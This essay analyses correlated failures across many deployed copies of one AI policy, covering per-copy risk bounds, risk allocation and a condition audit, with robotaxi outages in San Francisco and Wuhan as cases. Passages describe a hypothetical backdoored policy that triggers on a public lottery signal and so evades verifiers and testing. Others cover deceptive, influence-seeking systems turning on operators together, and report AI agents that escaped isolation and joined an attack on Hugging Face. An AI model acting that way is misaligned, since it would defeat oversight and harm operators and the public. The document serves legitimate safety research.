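# Simultaneous failures across many copies of one AI policy, and how to bound them

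## What a safety bound on one copy promises, and what it leaves open

Engineers commonly express the safety of a machine as a cap on how often it fails, such as one dangerous fault in a given number of hours. Some AI safety researchers want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems. Such a guarantee usually covers a single system. But a company that has trained an AI system can run it in thousands of places at once, and identical systems tend to react in the same way to the same trouble, so many of them can fail at the same time. Engineers call it common-mode failure when several units fail in the same way from one shared cause. Capping the failure rate of each unit separately gives little protection against it.

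A *policy* is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. In most current systems, the rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, which are numbers adjusted during training. A *copy* is one deployed instance of a policy. Copies share the same weights and decision rule, but each receives its own inputs. The *fleet* is all copies of one policy in service at the same time, and n is the number of copies in it.

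A *shared condition* is one that many copies meet at the same time, such as a citywide blackout. Z stands for the state of all shared conditions. A *private condition* is one that a copy meets independently of the others, such as a sensor fault caused by ordinary wear. A bad production batch, however, can cause sensor faults in many copies. Whether a condition is shared depends on the fleet as well as the event. A flooded underpass is private for vehicles spread across a continent but shared for forty vehicles queuing in front of it.

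A *per-copy bound* is a guarantee that one copy fails with probability at most δ over a stated period, here a day. Write X_i = 1 if copy i fails during the day and X_i = 0 if it does not. The bound is then

P(X_i = 1) ≤ δ for every copy i.

The number δ is the *risk allowance*. An optimized policy may use all of it, if tolerating some failures lets the policy do better at its task. The probability on the left is an average over everything the copy might meet, shared conditions included:

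P(X_i = 1) = Σ_z P(Z = z) · P(X_i = 1 | Z = z).

A safety bound on one copy limits its overall probability of failure to δ. A copy with a small chance of failing in every state of the world can satisfy this bound. So can a copy that always fails in one rare state and never fails in any other, provided the rare state has probability δ or less.

### Where such a bound could come from

Today most evidence about the safety of an AI system comes from testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, object that testers can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. They point to ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They propose instead a family of methods, "guaranteed safe AI", that would attach a quantitative guarantee to a system. It has three components:

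- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

One example is a driverless car. The specification is a rulebook, a partly ranked set of driving rules. The world model covers the scenarios in which the car operates: the other road users and how they behave, the layout of the space, the time of day, the weather, and the other parts of the car. Onboard monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and hand over to a backup system if they do not.

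Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by what they deliver, from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. A level 9 verifier returns a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the bound. If the specification concerns one copy over one day, this is a per-copy bound δ. A proof that the copy never fails is the special case δ = 0.

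All of this depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for that. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the policy meets the specification over m steps. Then the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. If ε is one in a million and m is 1,000, that is about 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% matters more for a fleet than for a single machine, because every copy relies on the same proof and the same model. For example, if the model misdescribes how drivers behave at dead traffic lights, the error affects all copies on the same evening.

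*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether anyone can carry out the programme for powerful AI systems. It develops one part of the programme, a bound that a guardrail would calculate while the system runs. The method considers many hypotheses about the world and weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. For a proposed action, it selects the hypothesis for which the weight multiplied by the predicted probability of harm is highest. In the simplest setting, with enough independent data and some initial weight on the true hypothesis, the harm probability under the selected hypothesis is at least as high as the true one. The guardrail can reject any action whose harm probability under the selected hypothesis exceeds a threshold.

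This bound is stricter than one on a daily average because it applies to the current context, even during a blackout. But it still covers only one action by one copy. It also holds only with some probability, and copies that use the same estimates would probably share the errors in them.

The guarantee could cover the whole fleet, because the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give does not confine it to one copy. They want the specification to encode risk criteria that society sets, ideally through collective deliberation, and they mention the *societal risk curve*, which gives the yearly frequency of adverse events of a given magnitude. A day on which thousands of copies fail is an event of large magnitude, so a specification for the fleet could limit how often such days occur. A specification for one car cannot limit that frequency, because it does not include the number of other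 cars that fail.

### Ten thousand copies and one expected failure a day

Take a fleet of n = 10,000 copies with a per-copy bound of δ = 1 in 10,000 per day, and suppose that each copy uses its whole allowance. Let K be the number of copies that fail on a given day, so that K = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on each other. Hence

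E[K] = nδ = 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

The per-copy figure implies one expected failure a day across the fleet, but it doesn't determine how likely many copies are to fail at the same time. That also depends on how failures in different copies are correlated.

Suppose first that they are independent, because every failure comes from a private condition. The probability that no copy fails is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. K is binomial and very close to Poisson with mean 1, so P(K = k) ≈ e^(−1)/k!. Exactly one copy fails on about 37% of days. Five or more fail on about one day in 270, and ten or more on about one day in 9 million, roughly once in 25,000 years. The operator of such a fleet can plan repair crews around a steady rate of single failures.

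Now suppose Z has one bad state, which occurs with probability 1 in 10,000 on any day. All 10,000 copies fail on a day when Z is in that state, and none fail on any other day.

| | All failures independent | All failures from one shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given copy fails on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | about 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
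| Days with at least ten failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Days on which all 10,000 copies fail | 1 in 10^40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The per-copy bound holds in both columns. An inspector who followed a single copy indefinitely would measure the same failure rate in either fleet. But days with ten or more failures are about 900 times as frequent in the second fleet as in the first. Real fleets lie between these extremes, and deciding which extreme is worse takes a separate argument.

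Watching the whole fleet would reveal the difference, though perhaps too late. The independent fleet has its first failure within days. The other fleet meets its bad state about once in 27 years, and it has a 69% chance of running for ten years without a failure. An operator could easily take ten clean years as evidence that the copies are far safer than the bound requires, even though each copy's failure probability is the full δ that the bound allows.

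The same problem affects any calculation that multiplies failure probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues state the usual rule for redundant components. If each of two components fails at a rate of at most 1 in N, *and the failures are independent*, both fail together at a rate of at most 1 in N². Suppose an operator installs a second copy of the policy from the example as a backup. With independent failures, both copies fail on about one day in 100 million. If all failures come from the one bad state, both fail on one day in 10,000, the same rate as for a single copy.

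### How the concern entered AI safety

AI safety researchers described correlated failure in large-scale scenarios well before they had calculations of this kind. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that has handed much of its work to automated systems, some of which seek influence and behave well only while doing so serves that aim. Eventually the society can no longer recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". He expected the trigger to be a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail after a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems away from their training conditions, and those fail as well.

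In that cascade, one failure helps to cause the next. In the example of the shared-condition fleet, the blackout is enough to make the copies fail together, even if they have no aims of their own and no contact with each other. Christiano worried that a society good at stopping small failures might get no medium-sized warnings before the large one. The fleet that fails on one day in 10,000 also gives no medium-sized warnings.

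A broader argument about similarity circulated among alignment researchers soon afterwards. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train a rival, and the few that compete will probably imitate what has already worked. The advanced systems in use at any one time should therefore resemble each other, including in whether they are *aligned*, meaning that they pursue what their operators intend. If they are misaligned and deceptive, they would all turn on their operators at once or not at all, so no isolated case would give an early warning.

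Critics replied that systems with similar algorithms may still differ in alignment, because developers fine-tune a base model (train it further) on different data for different jobs. The defence was that this sort of fine-tuning only points a general system at a task, and does not change whether the system is trying to do the tasks its users want or has some other objective. This defence seems to work only if advanced systems have fairly coherent objectives of their own, and its proponent admitted to being quite unsure that they do.

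The objection has little force for a fleet in the strict sense, because the copies share their weights. It matters for borderline cases, such as ten thousand separately fine-tuned descendants of one model. These are not copies of one policy, and we would need to measure how similarly they fail.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note that only well-resourced organizations can afford to build the best foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many applications. If this trend continues, they argue, many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models and so share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. The argument does not depend on deception or on what future systems want, and it also applies to products from different companies that use the same model.

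The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, states that agents that use the same base model or the same tools "may also exhibit correlated failures". Shared tools matter because agents with quite different weights can still depend on one mapping service or one database. The report adds that evidence from deployed systems "remains limited", although the risk may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. As of February 2026, the assessment treated correlated failure as a plausible risk and made no claim about how often it happens.

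Some researchers have measured correlated failure in small systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reviews a study of three agents that sorted cases from intrusion-detection and hospital-readmission data. The agents erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. More than half of the errors occurred while the agents agreed, so agreement was a poor sign of correctness. The three agents were different kinds of classical statistical model, so the figure is a poor guide to identical copies of a neural network. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also finds no bound in the earlier work on correlated failure that it reviews. Without a bound, an operator who knows that failures correlate still doesn't know what level of reliability to certify.

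## Find the conditions in which the policy is allowed to fail

A per-copy bound limits how often a copy fails but doesn't restrict the conditions in which it fails. An assessor has to find those conditions before calculating anything about the fleet, because they determine whether copies fail together. Even before looking, the assessor has reason to suspect that shared conditions will use up much of the risk allowance. The argument for this has four premises.

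1. Training or planning selects the policy with the highest value among those that fail with probability at most δ.
2. A precaution costs something every day, and dropping it makes the copy fail in the condition it guarded against. The selected policy therefore lacks the precautions whose removal saves the most per unit of added failure probability.
3. Every copy runs the same policy, so every copy lacks the same precautions.
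4. The missing precautions guard against shared conditions.

If all four are true, the copies fail on the same days. The first three only give every copy the same weaknesses. Ten thousand cars that fail when a sensor is faulty still fail one at a time if their sensors wear out independently.

The first premise describes a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as the explosion of a chemical plant, which may happen above some temperature or pressure. The paper looks for the highest-value policy among those whose risk stays below a threshold, and it states that it does not aim to minimize risk. The problem therefore does not reward a policy for reducing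 its risk further once it is below the threshold.

### Four precautions and one allowance

Suppose the 10,000 copies drive cars in one city, and the policy can include or omit any of four precautions, each for a different condition. To keep the arithmetic simple, a copy without the precaution for a condition always fails in that condition, a copy with it never does, and no two conditions occur on the same day.

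| Condition | Daily saving per copy from dropping the precaution | Probability per day | Saving divided by probability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 8 | 0.00004 | 200,000 | shared |
| Flash flood | 6 | 0.00005 | 120,000 | shared |
| Fault in the copy's own sensor | 3 | 0.00005 | 60,000 | private |
| Unusual pedestrian | 4 | 0.0001 | 40,000 | private |

Write s_c for the saving and p_c for the probability of condition c. The best policy drops the set D of precautions that solves

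maximize Σ_{c in D} s_c subject to Σ_{c in D} p_c ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.0001, the best choice is to drop the precautions against blackouts and floods, which uses 0.00009 of the 0.0001 allowance and saves 14 a day. Dropping those against blackouts and sensor faults saves 11, and dropping those against floods and sensor faults saves 9. Dropping only the precaution against the pedestrian uses the whole allowance and saves 4. Every other combination of two or more exceeds the allowance.

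Many training methods would reach the same choice through a penalty. They subtract λ times the failure probability from the policy's value, and adjust λ until the limit holds. At λ = 100,000, dropping the blackout precaution adds 8 to the value and 4 to the penalty, and dropping the flood precaution adds 6 to the value and 5 to the penalty, so the policy drops both. It keeps the sensor precaution, because dropping it would add 3 to the value and 5 to the penalty, and the pedestrian precaution, because dropping it would add 4 to the value and 10 to the penalty.

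In this fleet, all 10,000 cars fail together with probability 0.00009 per day, or about once in 30 years. If the developers ruled out shared conditions, their best remaining choice would be to drop the pedestrian precaution, and about one car would fail per day. That fleet would have slightly more failures on average, 1 per day against 0.9, and would save 10 less per car each day, or 100,000 less across the fleet. The developers might gladly accept this to avoid losing every car at once, but an optimization that counts only one copy's failures doesn't account for whether the copies fail together.

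### Evidence that optimizers spend risk where it pays

Engineers who plan routes for robots study the second premise under the name *risk allocation*. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate it with a racing driver who wants the fastest time with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at corners but hardly any on straights, so a good driver takes the risk at the corners and keeps a wide margin elsewhere.

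Their algorithm divides the allowance for a whole mission into shares for single time steps, δ_1 + … + δ_T ≤ δ. This is safe because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for each step. The algorithm begins with equal shares and plans the best path. It then moves some of the unused risk from steps where the path stays clear of the safety margin to steps where the path touches it. Then it plans again with the new shares, and no round makes the plan worse.

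Ono and Williams tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to travel as close as possible to the seafloor of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older method that spread the risk evenly failed in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. The new method failed in 3.7% of runs and lowered the vehicle's average height above the seafloor by 44%. It assigned much of the risk to a few critical points, such as the top of an underwater mountain.

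Other work on planning supports this. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), dividing the risk equally left the true risk far below the allocated risk, and optimizing the division brought the two close together. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a limited resource that a planner distributes to minimize cost. The distribution matters even when the total is fixed. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three ways of dividing one risk budget over the steps of a simple control task. Putting most of the risk in the later steps allowed the strongest control input and broke the true limit with an average probability of 1.74%. Putting most of it in the earlier steps gave a weaker input and reduced that probability to 0.25%.

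This is good evidence for the second premise but much weaker evidence for the fourth, because all these planners divide risk within a single mission. A hundred underwater vehicles with the same plan would all take their largest risk at the top of the same mountain, but any crashes would still be independent if each vehicle met its own random currents. For the vehicles to crash together, one current would have to push them all.

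### Why shared conditions may cost the most to guard against

The closest proof of the fourth premise comes from finance, where everyone faces the same market. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who maximizes expected utility but must keep the probability that their final wealth falls below some floor at or under α. Banks use such limits, called *value at risk*. In the model, each state of the market has a price, which is the cost of securing one unit of wealth in that state, divided by the state's probability. The price is highest when the market does badly.

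When the limit binds, the best strategy splits the states by price. In the cheap states, the investor behaves like someone without a limit. In the middle range, the investor buys just enough protection to end at the floor. The investor buys no protection in the most expensive states, which are the worst states of the market and have a total probability of exactly α. In those states, the investor loses more than an investor without a limit would.

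The set of unprotected states depends on α and the market prices, but not on the investor's tastes or starting wealth. Two investors with different aims would therefore leave themselves exposed to the same crash. This suggests that policies trained separately for different jobs could also fail in the same conditions, as long as the same precautions would greatly reduce performance in all of those jobs.

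The theorem assumes a market in which investors can insure against any state at a known price. A fleet of cars has no such market, but something similar can still happen when precautions rely on pooled help. In the example, about one car in the fleet has a sensor fault every two days, so a couple of human operators could rescue each one remotely. A blackout would require help for 10,000 cars at once, so protecting against it with operators is far more expensive. A precaution built into each car, such as a spare sensor, costs the same whether the cars fail separately or together.

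Many bond investors rely on credit ratings, which estimate expected payoffs but leave out the state of the economy in which a default would happen. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2007) argues that these investors are likely to be attracted to bonds that default only in severe economic conditions. It shows that many structured finance products resembled such bonds and offered far less compensation than alternatives with comparable payoffs. An operator who compares policies only by their per-copy bounds likewise ignores the conditions in which each policy fails.

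### Where the argument can fail

Rare conditions need not be shared, and the example's result depends on its numbers. Suppose a car must drive slowly all day to cope with unusual pedestrians, so that dropping this precaution saves 25 instead of 4. The best policy then drops only this precaution, and all failures are private. The mathematics does not favour shared conditions as such. A precaution against a rare condition is a better candidate for removal because it has drawbacks every day but helps only when the condition occurs, and this is equally true for rare private faults.

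Even a shared condition rarely affects every copy the same way. During a blackout, cars that are parked or on a motorway may have no trouble. If 30% of the cars are at junctions with traffic lights, about 3,000 fail instead of 10,000. The blackout then uses only 0.000012 of each copy's allowance, which leaves more for other failures.

Conditions are also local. Suppose the fleet operates in ten cities with 1,000 cars each, and blackouts strike the cities independently. A blackout now stops 1,000 cars instead of all 10,000, but one occurs somewhere in the fleet about every 7 years instead of every 68, so the expected number of failures is unchanged.

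Training optimizes a policy only approximately. Learning algorithms often produce policies that exceed the failure limit, and planners can too. Ono and Williams also tested an earlier planner that checked the 5% limit on a small sample of simulated disturbances, and its plan failed 8.5% of the time. Errors in optimization make it harder to predict which precautions a policy will lack, but they don't make its copies differ, because the copies have the same weights.

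The same reply applies if several policies are equally good, because training arrives at one of them and the developer copies it 10,000 times. Ties would matter if the developer trained several policies separately, since each run might produce a policy that drops different precautions. Basak and Shapiro's result suggests that the runs would differ in this way only when the costs are close.

### Why randomization helps little

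Copies with identical weights can still act differently if the policy randomizes. If each car drew its own random number to decide whether to prepare for a blackout, only some cars would fail during one. But an optimal policy gains little from randomizing.

The result concerns *Markov decision processes*, models in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* process also limits an expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki show that the probability of failure can be written as an expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 if the system ends in an error state and 0 otherwise.

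Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Value and failure probability are both linear in these numbers, so finding the best policy is a linear program. It has one equation for each of the |S| states, which makes visits to that state match arrivals there, and one more constraint that limits the failure probability. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, which means at most |S| + 1 here. Each state that the system visits needs at least one nonzero variable, so at most one state has two, and the policy randomizes only in that state.

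*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives the general version, based on a 1999 textbook by Altman: some optimal policy randomizes in at most as many places as there are constraints. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a similar count for an objective that depends only on one tail of the reward distribution. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes an equivalent form of the optimum. With one constraint, the system can choose at random once, at the start, between two deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state.

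In the example, allowing failure in blackouts and floods leaves 0.00001 of the allowance unused. If the policy decides on each precaution in turn, so that each decision is a separate state, it can also drop the sensor precaution with probability 0.2. This uses the remaining 0.00001 and raises the saving from 14 to 14.6. Each car then follows one of two policies, but both fail in blackouts and floods, so the randomization does not stop the cars from failing together in those conditions.

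Randomizing can help when the one state in which the policy randomizes involves a shared condition. With an allowance of 0.00006, the best policy would always drop the blackout precaution and would drop the flood precaution with probability 0.4. If the cars drew their random numbers independently, a flood would stop about 4,000 of them, but a blackout would still stop them all. The theorem guarantees only that one such optimum exists, so when several policies tie, some of them may randomize in more states. An operator could split the allowance between groups of cars, but optimizing over one copy gives no reason to do so.

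### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether trained policies concentrate their failures in shared conditions. The nearest evidence is about how unevenly failures are spread across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested policies for simulated robots, trained with a limit of 25 on the expected cost of safety violations per episode. On three navigation tasks with five standard algorithms, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit when averaged over all episodes. On the task where all five algorithms were compared, the three with the highest rewards had mean costs of 47 to 52.

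On a task in which the robot pushes an object, one policy's mean cost was 20, within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204. Since a tenth of 204 is about 20, those episodes accounted for nearly all the cost. But the policy earned almost no reward, so it was hardly trading risk for performance. Uneven failure is common in these experiments but not inevitable. On tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, several methods performed well and kept even the worst episodes within the cost limit.

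Tetteh and Fleming attribute part of the problem to the penalty method, because the penalty depends only on the mean cost. Two policies with the same mean cost receive the same penalty, even if their costs are distributed differently. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of limits on expected cost, which let a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

Neither work separates shared from private conditions. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, each episode had a new layout of hazards, and the policies chose their actions without randomness. Copies that met the same layout would probably have had similarly bad episodes, though no one tested this.

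A similar problem has been measured in image classification. *Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%, averaged over all images. The sets can therefore miss the right label more often for some kinds of image than for others, and *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that one common version can favour easy cases. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), sets with a 90% target contained the right label for 95% of the easiest images and 68% of the images on which the classifier ranked the right label fourth to sixth.

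The same experiment then added a penalty on large sets, which stands in for the pressure for value. Under the strongest penalty, coverage of the easiest images rose to 98%, and coverage of the harder group fell to 64%. A milder penalty had raised coverage of the harder group to 71%, so coverage did not fall steadily as the penalty grew. Most of the gap existed before any penalty, so an average guarantee can hide concentrated errors even without strong optimization. If fog made the images hard for every camera in a city at once, those errors would happen at the same time.

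### A policy that fails everywhere on a public signal

So far, a shared failure has required a hazard that is hard to guard against. But a policy can also meet the per-copy bound and fail in every copy at once without any hazard. Suppose a lottery publishes four random digits each morning, and every car receives them. The policy drives perfectly unless the digits are 0000, in which case every car fails.

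As in the earlier fleet with one bad state, each copy meets its bound and all 10,000 fail together on one day in 10,000. No policy that meets the bound can have a higher chance of total failure, because the whole fleet can fail only on days when the first copy fails:

P(K = n) ≤ P(X_1 = 1) ≤ δ.

A sound verifier that checked only the per-copy bound would correctly approve this policy. Testing would probably miss the failure too. A tester who simulated 1,000 days with random lottery digits would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Watching all 10,000 cars for one real day would sample only one lottery draw. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model could even contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know it.

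Ordinary optimization would not produce the lottery policy, since failing on 0000 saves nothing. Producing it would take sabotage or an influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described. A public signal would let copies of such a system act at the same moment without exchanging messages. A software bug that appears on one calendar date also makes copies fail together, but by accident.

### Other routes to simultaneous failure

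Joint failures can come from a *shared blind spot* as well as from a spent allowance. A shared blind spot is a condition that the developers left out of the training data or the world model. The optimization never counted this condition, so the policy never traded a precaution against it for value. Retraining with a smaller δ would therefore not fix the blind spot, and the true failure probability may exceed δ. In a gradual example from Dalrymple and colleagues, human drivers get used to driverless cars and may then drive more aggressively around them, so a safety assessment based on earlier traffic may stop being valid. That change would affect every copy in the fleet.

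A *shared infrastructure fault*, such as an outage of a map server that all the cars use, can stop them all however good the policy is. One event can also cause failures in several ways. A blackout may turn off the traffic lights, a situation the policy has no precaution for, and also disable the mobile network the cars use to ask for help. If robotaxis are stranded at dead traffic lights, either problem or both could be the cause.

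Finally, a failure can spread from copy to copy, as in the cascade Christiano described. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

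### An audit of conditions

An assessor can look for all of these routes with one list. The audit has four steps.

1. List the conditions in which a copy might fail. Start with known hazards, then add every input that many copies receive in the same form, such as maps, dates, software updates and broadcast messages. Add each assumption of the world model that could become false everywhere at once.
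2. Estimate how much each condition contributes to a copy's failure probability. This is the probability that the condition reaches the copy, multiplied by the probability that the copy then fails. Divide it by the copy's total failure probability to get a share.
3. Mark each condition as shared or private for this particular fleet. List worn sensors and a bad batch of sensors separately.
4. Note how many copies the condition reaches at once.

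The second step should use measured behaviour wherever possible. The assessor can simulate a blackout, vary the position and traffic around each car, and count how often the policy fails. Repeating the test on a policy trained with a smaller δ is also worthwhile. If the failures disappear, the original policy probably failed in the blackout because the larger δ allowed it to. If they remain, a blind spot or an infrastructure fault is the more likely cause.

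If the best deterministic policy from the example drives 1,000 cars in each of ten cities, a blackout in one city reaches 1,000 cars at once, and a flash flood in one district reaches 200. In a fleet of n copies, a condition that reaches m copies at once, and any given copy with probability p per day, occurs somewhere in the fleet about np/m times per day.

| Condition | Contribution to a copy's daily failure probability | Share | Type | Copies reached at once | How often it occurs somewhere in the fleet |
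|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 0.00004 | 44% | shared | 1,000 | every 7 years |
| Flash flood | 0.00005 | 56% | shared | 200 | every 400 days |
| Fault in the copy's own sensor | 0 | 0% | private | 1 | every 2 days |
| Unusual pedestrian | 0 | 0% | private | 1 | every day |

A real audit also needs a row for failures that match no listed condition. If that row holds a large share of the failures, the list is incomplete, and the assessor should treat the unexplained failures as possibly shared across copies until there is evidence against it.

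The last column also shows how much operating experience can support each estimate. This fleet has about 180 sensor faults a year, so a wrong estimate for them would soon show up in its records. It has a blackout only about once in seven years, and the policy may change several times before the next one. The estimates for the conditions that reach the most copies therefore have to come mainly from simulation and drills.

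## Decide whether failing together is worse than failing apart

An audit can show that a blackout would stop 1,000 cars at once, but not whether that is worse than 1,000 cars stopping on separate days. Dependence between copies doesn't change the expected number of failures, nδ, so failing together is worse only if failures do more harm when they coincide.

Let h(k) be the harm when k copies fail together, with h(0) = 0, and let a(k) = h(k)/k be the harm per failure. Then

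E[h(K)] = Σ_{k≥1} a(k) · k · P(K = k).

The weights k · P(K = k) add up to E[K] = nδ. Expected harm is therefore nδ times a weighted average of the harm per failure, a(k), and dependence between copies changes only the weights. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a(k) is constant and dependence makes no difference. The fleet in which all copies fail together has the highest expected harm if a(k) rises with k, and the lowest if a(k) falls.

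In the example of 10,000 copies, nδ is 1. When failures are independent, about 92% of the weight is on days with one, two or three failures. When all failures come from one bad state, all of the weight is on k = 10,000. To compare these two fleets, an assessor mainly has to compare the harm per failure when up to three copies fail with the harm per failure when all 10,000 fail.

### A queue for help

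Suppose that N = 1,000 vehicles stop at the same moment and that remote staff clear s = 10 of them a minute. The i-th vehicle waits i/s minutes, so the total wait is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/s = N(N + 1)/2s ≈ N²/2s = 50,000 vehicle-minutes.

If 1,000 vehicles stop at once and staff clear ten a minute, the average vehicle waits 50 minutes and the last one waits 100. If the same vehicles stopped at separate times, each would wait only a tenth of a minute. The total wait is 50,000 vehicle-minutes when they stop together, 500 times the 100 vehicle-minutes when they stop separately.

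Doubling the staff halves the total wait, but halving the number of vehicles cuts it to a quarter. Spreading out the stops also reduces the wait. If the vehicles stop at a steady rate over T minutes, with T no longer than N/s, the total is about N²/2s − NT/2. Spreading the stops over 50 minutes halves the wait, and over 100 minutes the staff can keep up. For this kind of harm, k should therefore count the failures that overlap in time, since a daily count can hide a burst or suggest one that never happened.

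The formula also assumes that stopped vehicles don't block each other. During a blackout in San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free particular vehicles before they can move the rest. This lowers s when N is large, so the total wait grows faster than N².

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

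That blackout began with a fire at an electrical substation, which cut power to about a third of the city and turned off traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. The company gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion.

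San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the event in March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet is small enough that this figure almost certainly counts some cars several times. According to the authority, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

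Waymo's hotline for first responders also had a queue. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The infrastructure failed first, and the policy handled most of the dark traffic signals. But every car followed the same rule for requesting help, so the blackout made many of them ask the same support operation at once. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. That fits the queue model, in which waits stay short until requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

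Nobody outside the company can check the fit more closely, because Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The event also isn't evidence that a policy used a formal risk allowance. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, and nothing in its account suggests that an optimizer had dropped a precaution to improve performance within a failure limit.

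The blackout also shows how harm can depend on the shared condition Z as well as on the number of failures, k. A car that blocks a street does more harm when a fire engine needs to get through, and the fire that stopped the cars also created that need. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, warning that an earthquake would have been a problem. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators whose fleets exceed a certain size to meet extra permit requirements to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

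### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, at 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which had hundreds of them in the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reported that more than 100 had stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was standing in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

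*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 80 to 100 vehicles stopped. It describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger trapped on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

Reports conflict on the cause. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers, in order to collect data, had ordered moving vehicles to stop. According to 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that makes a car stop where it is to minimize risk.

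The lesson from the event depends on its cause. If engineers sent the order, the policy may have worked as designed, and the danger lay in a command channel that reached many cars at once. If the link failed, the infrastructure and the policy both contributed, because the cars responded by stopping in traffic. In either case, some passengers did not get support when they needed it.

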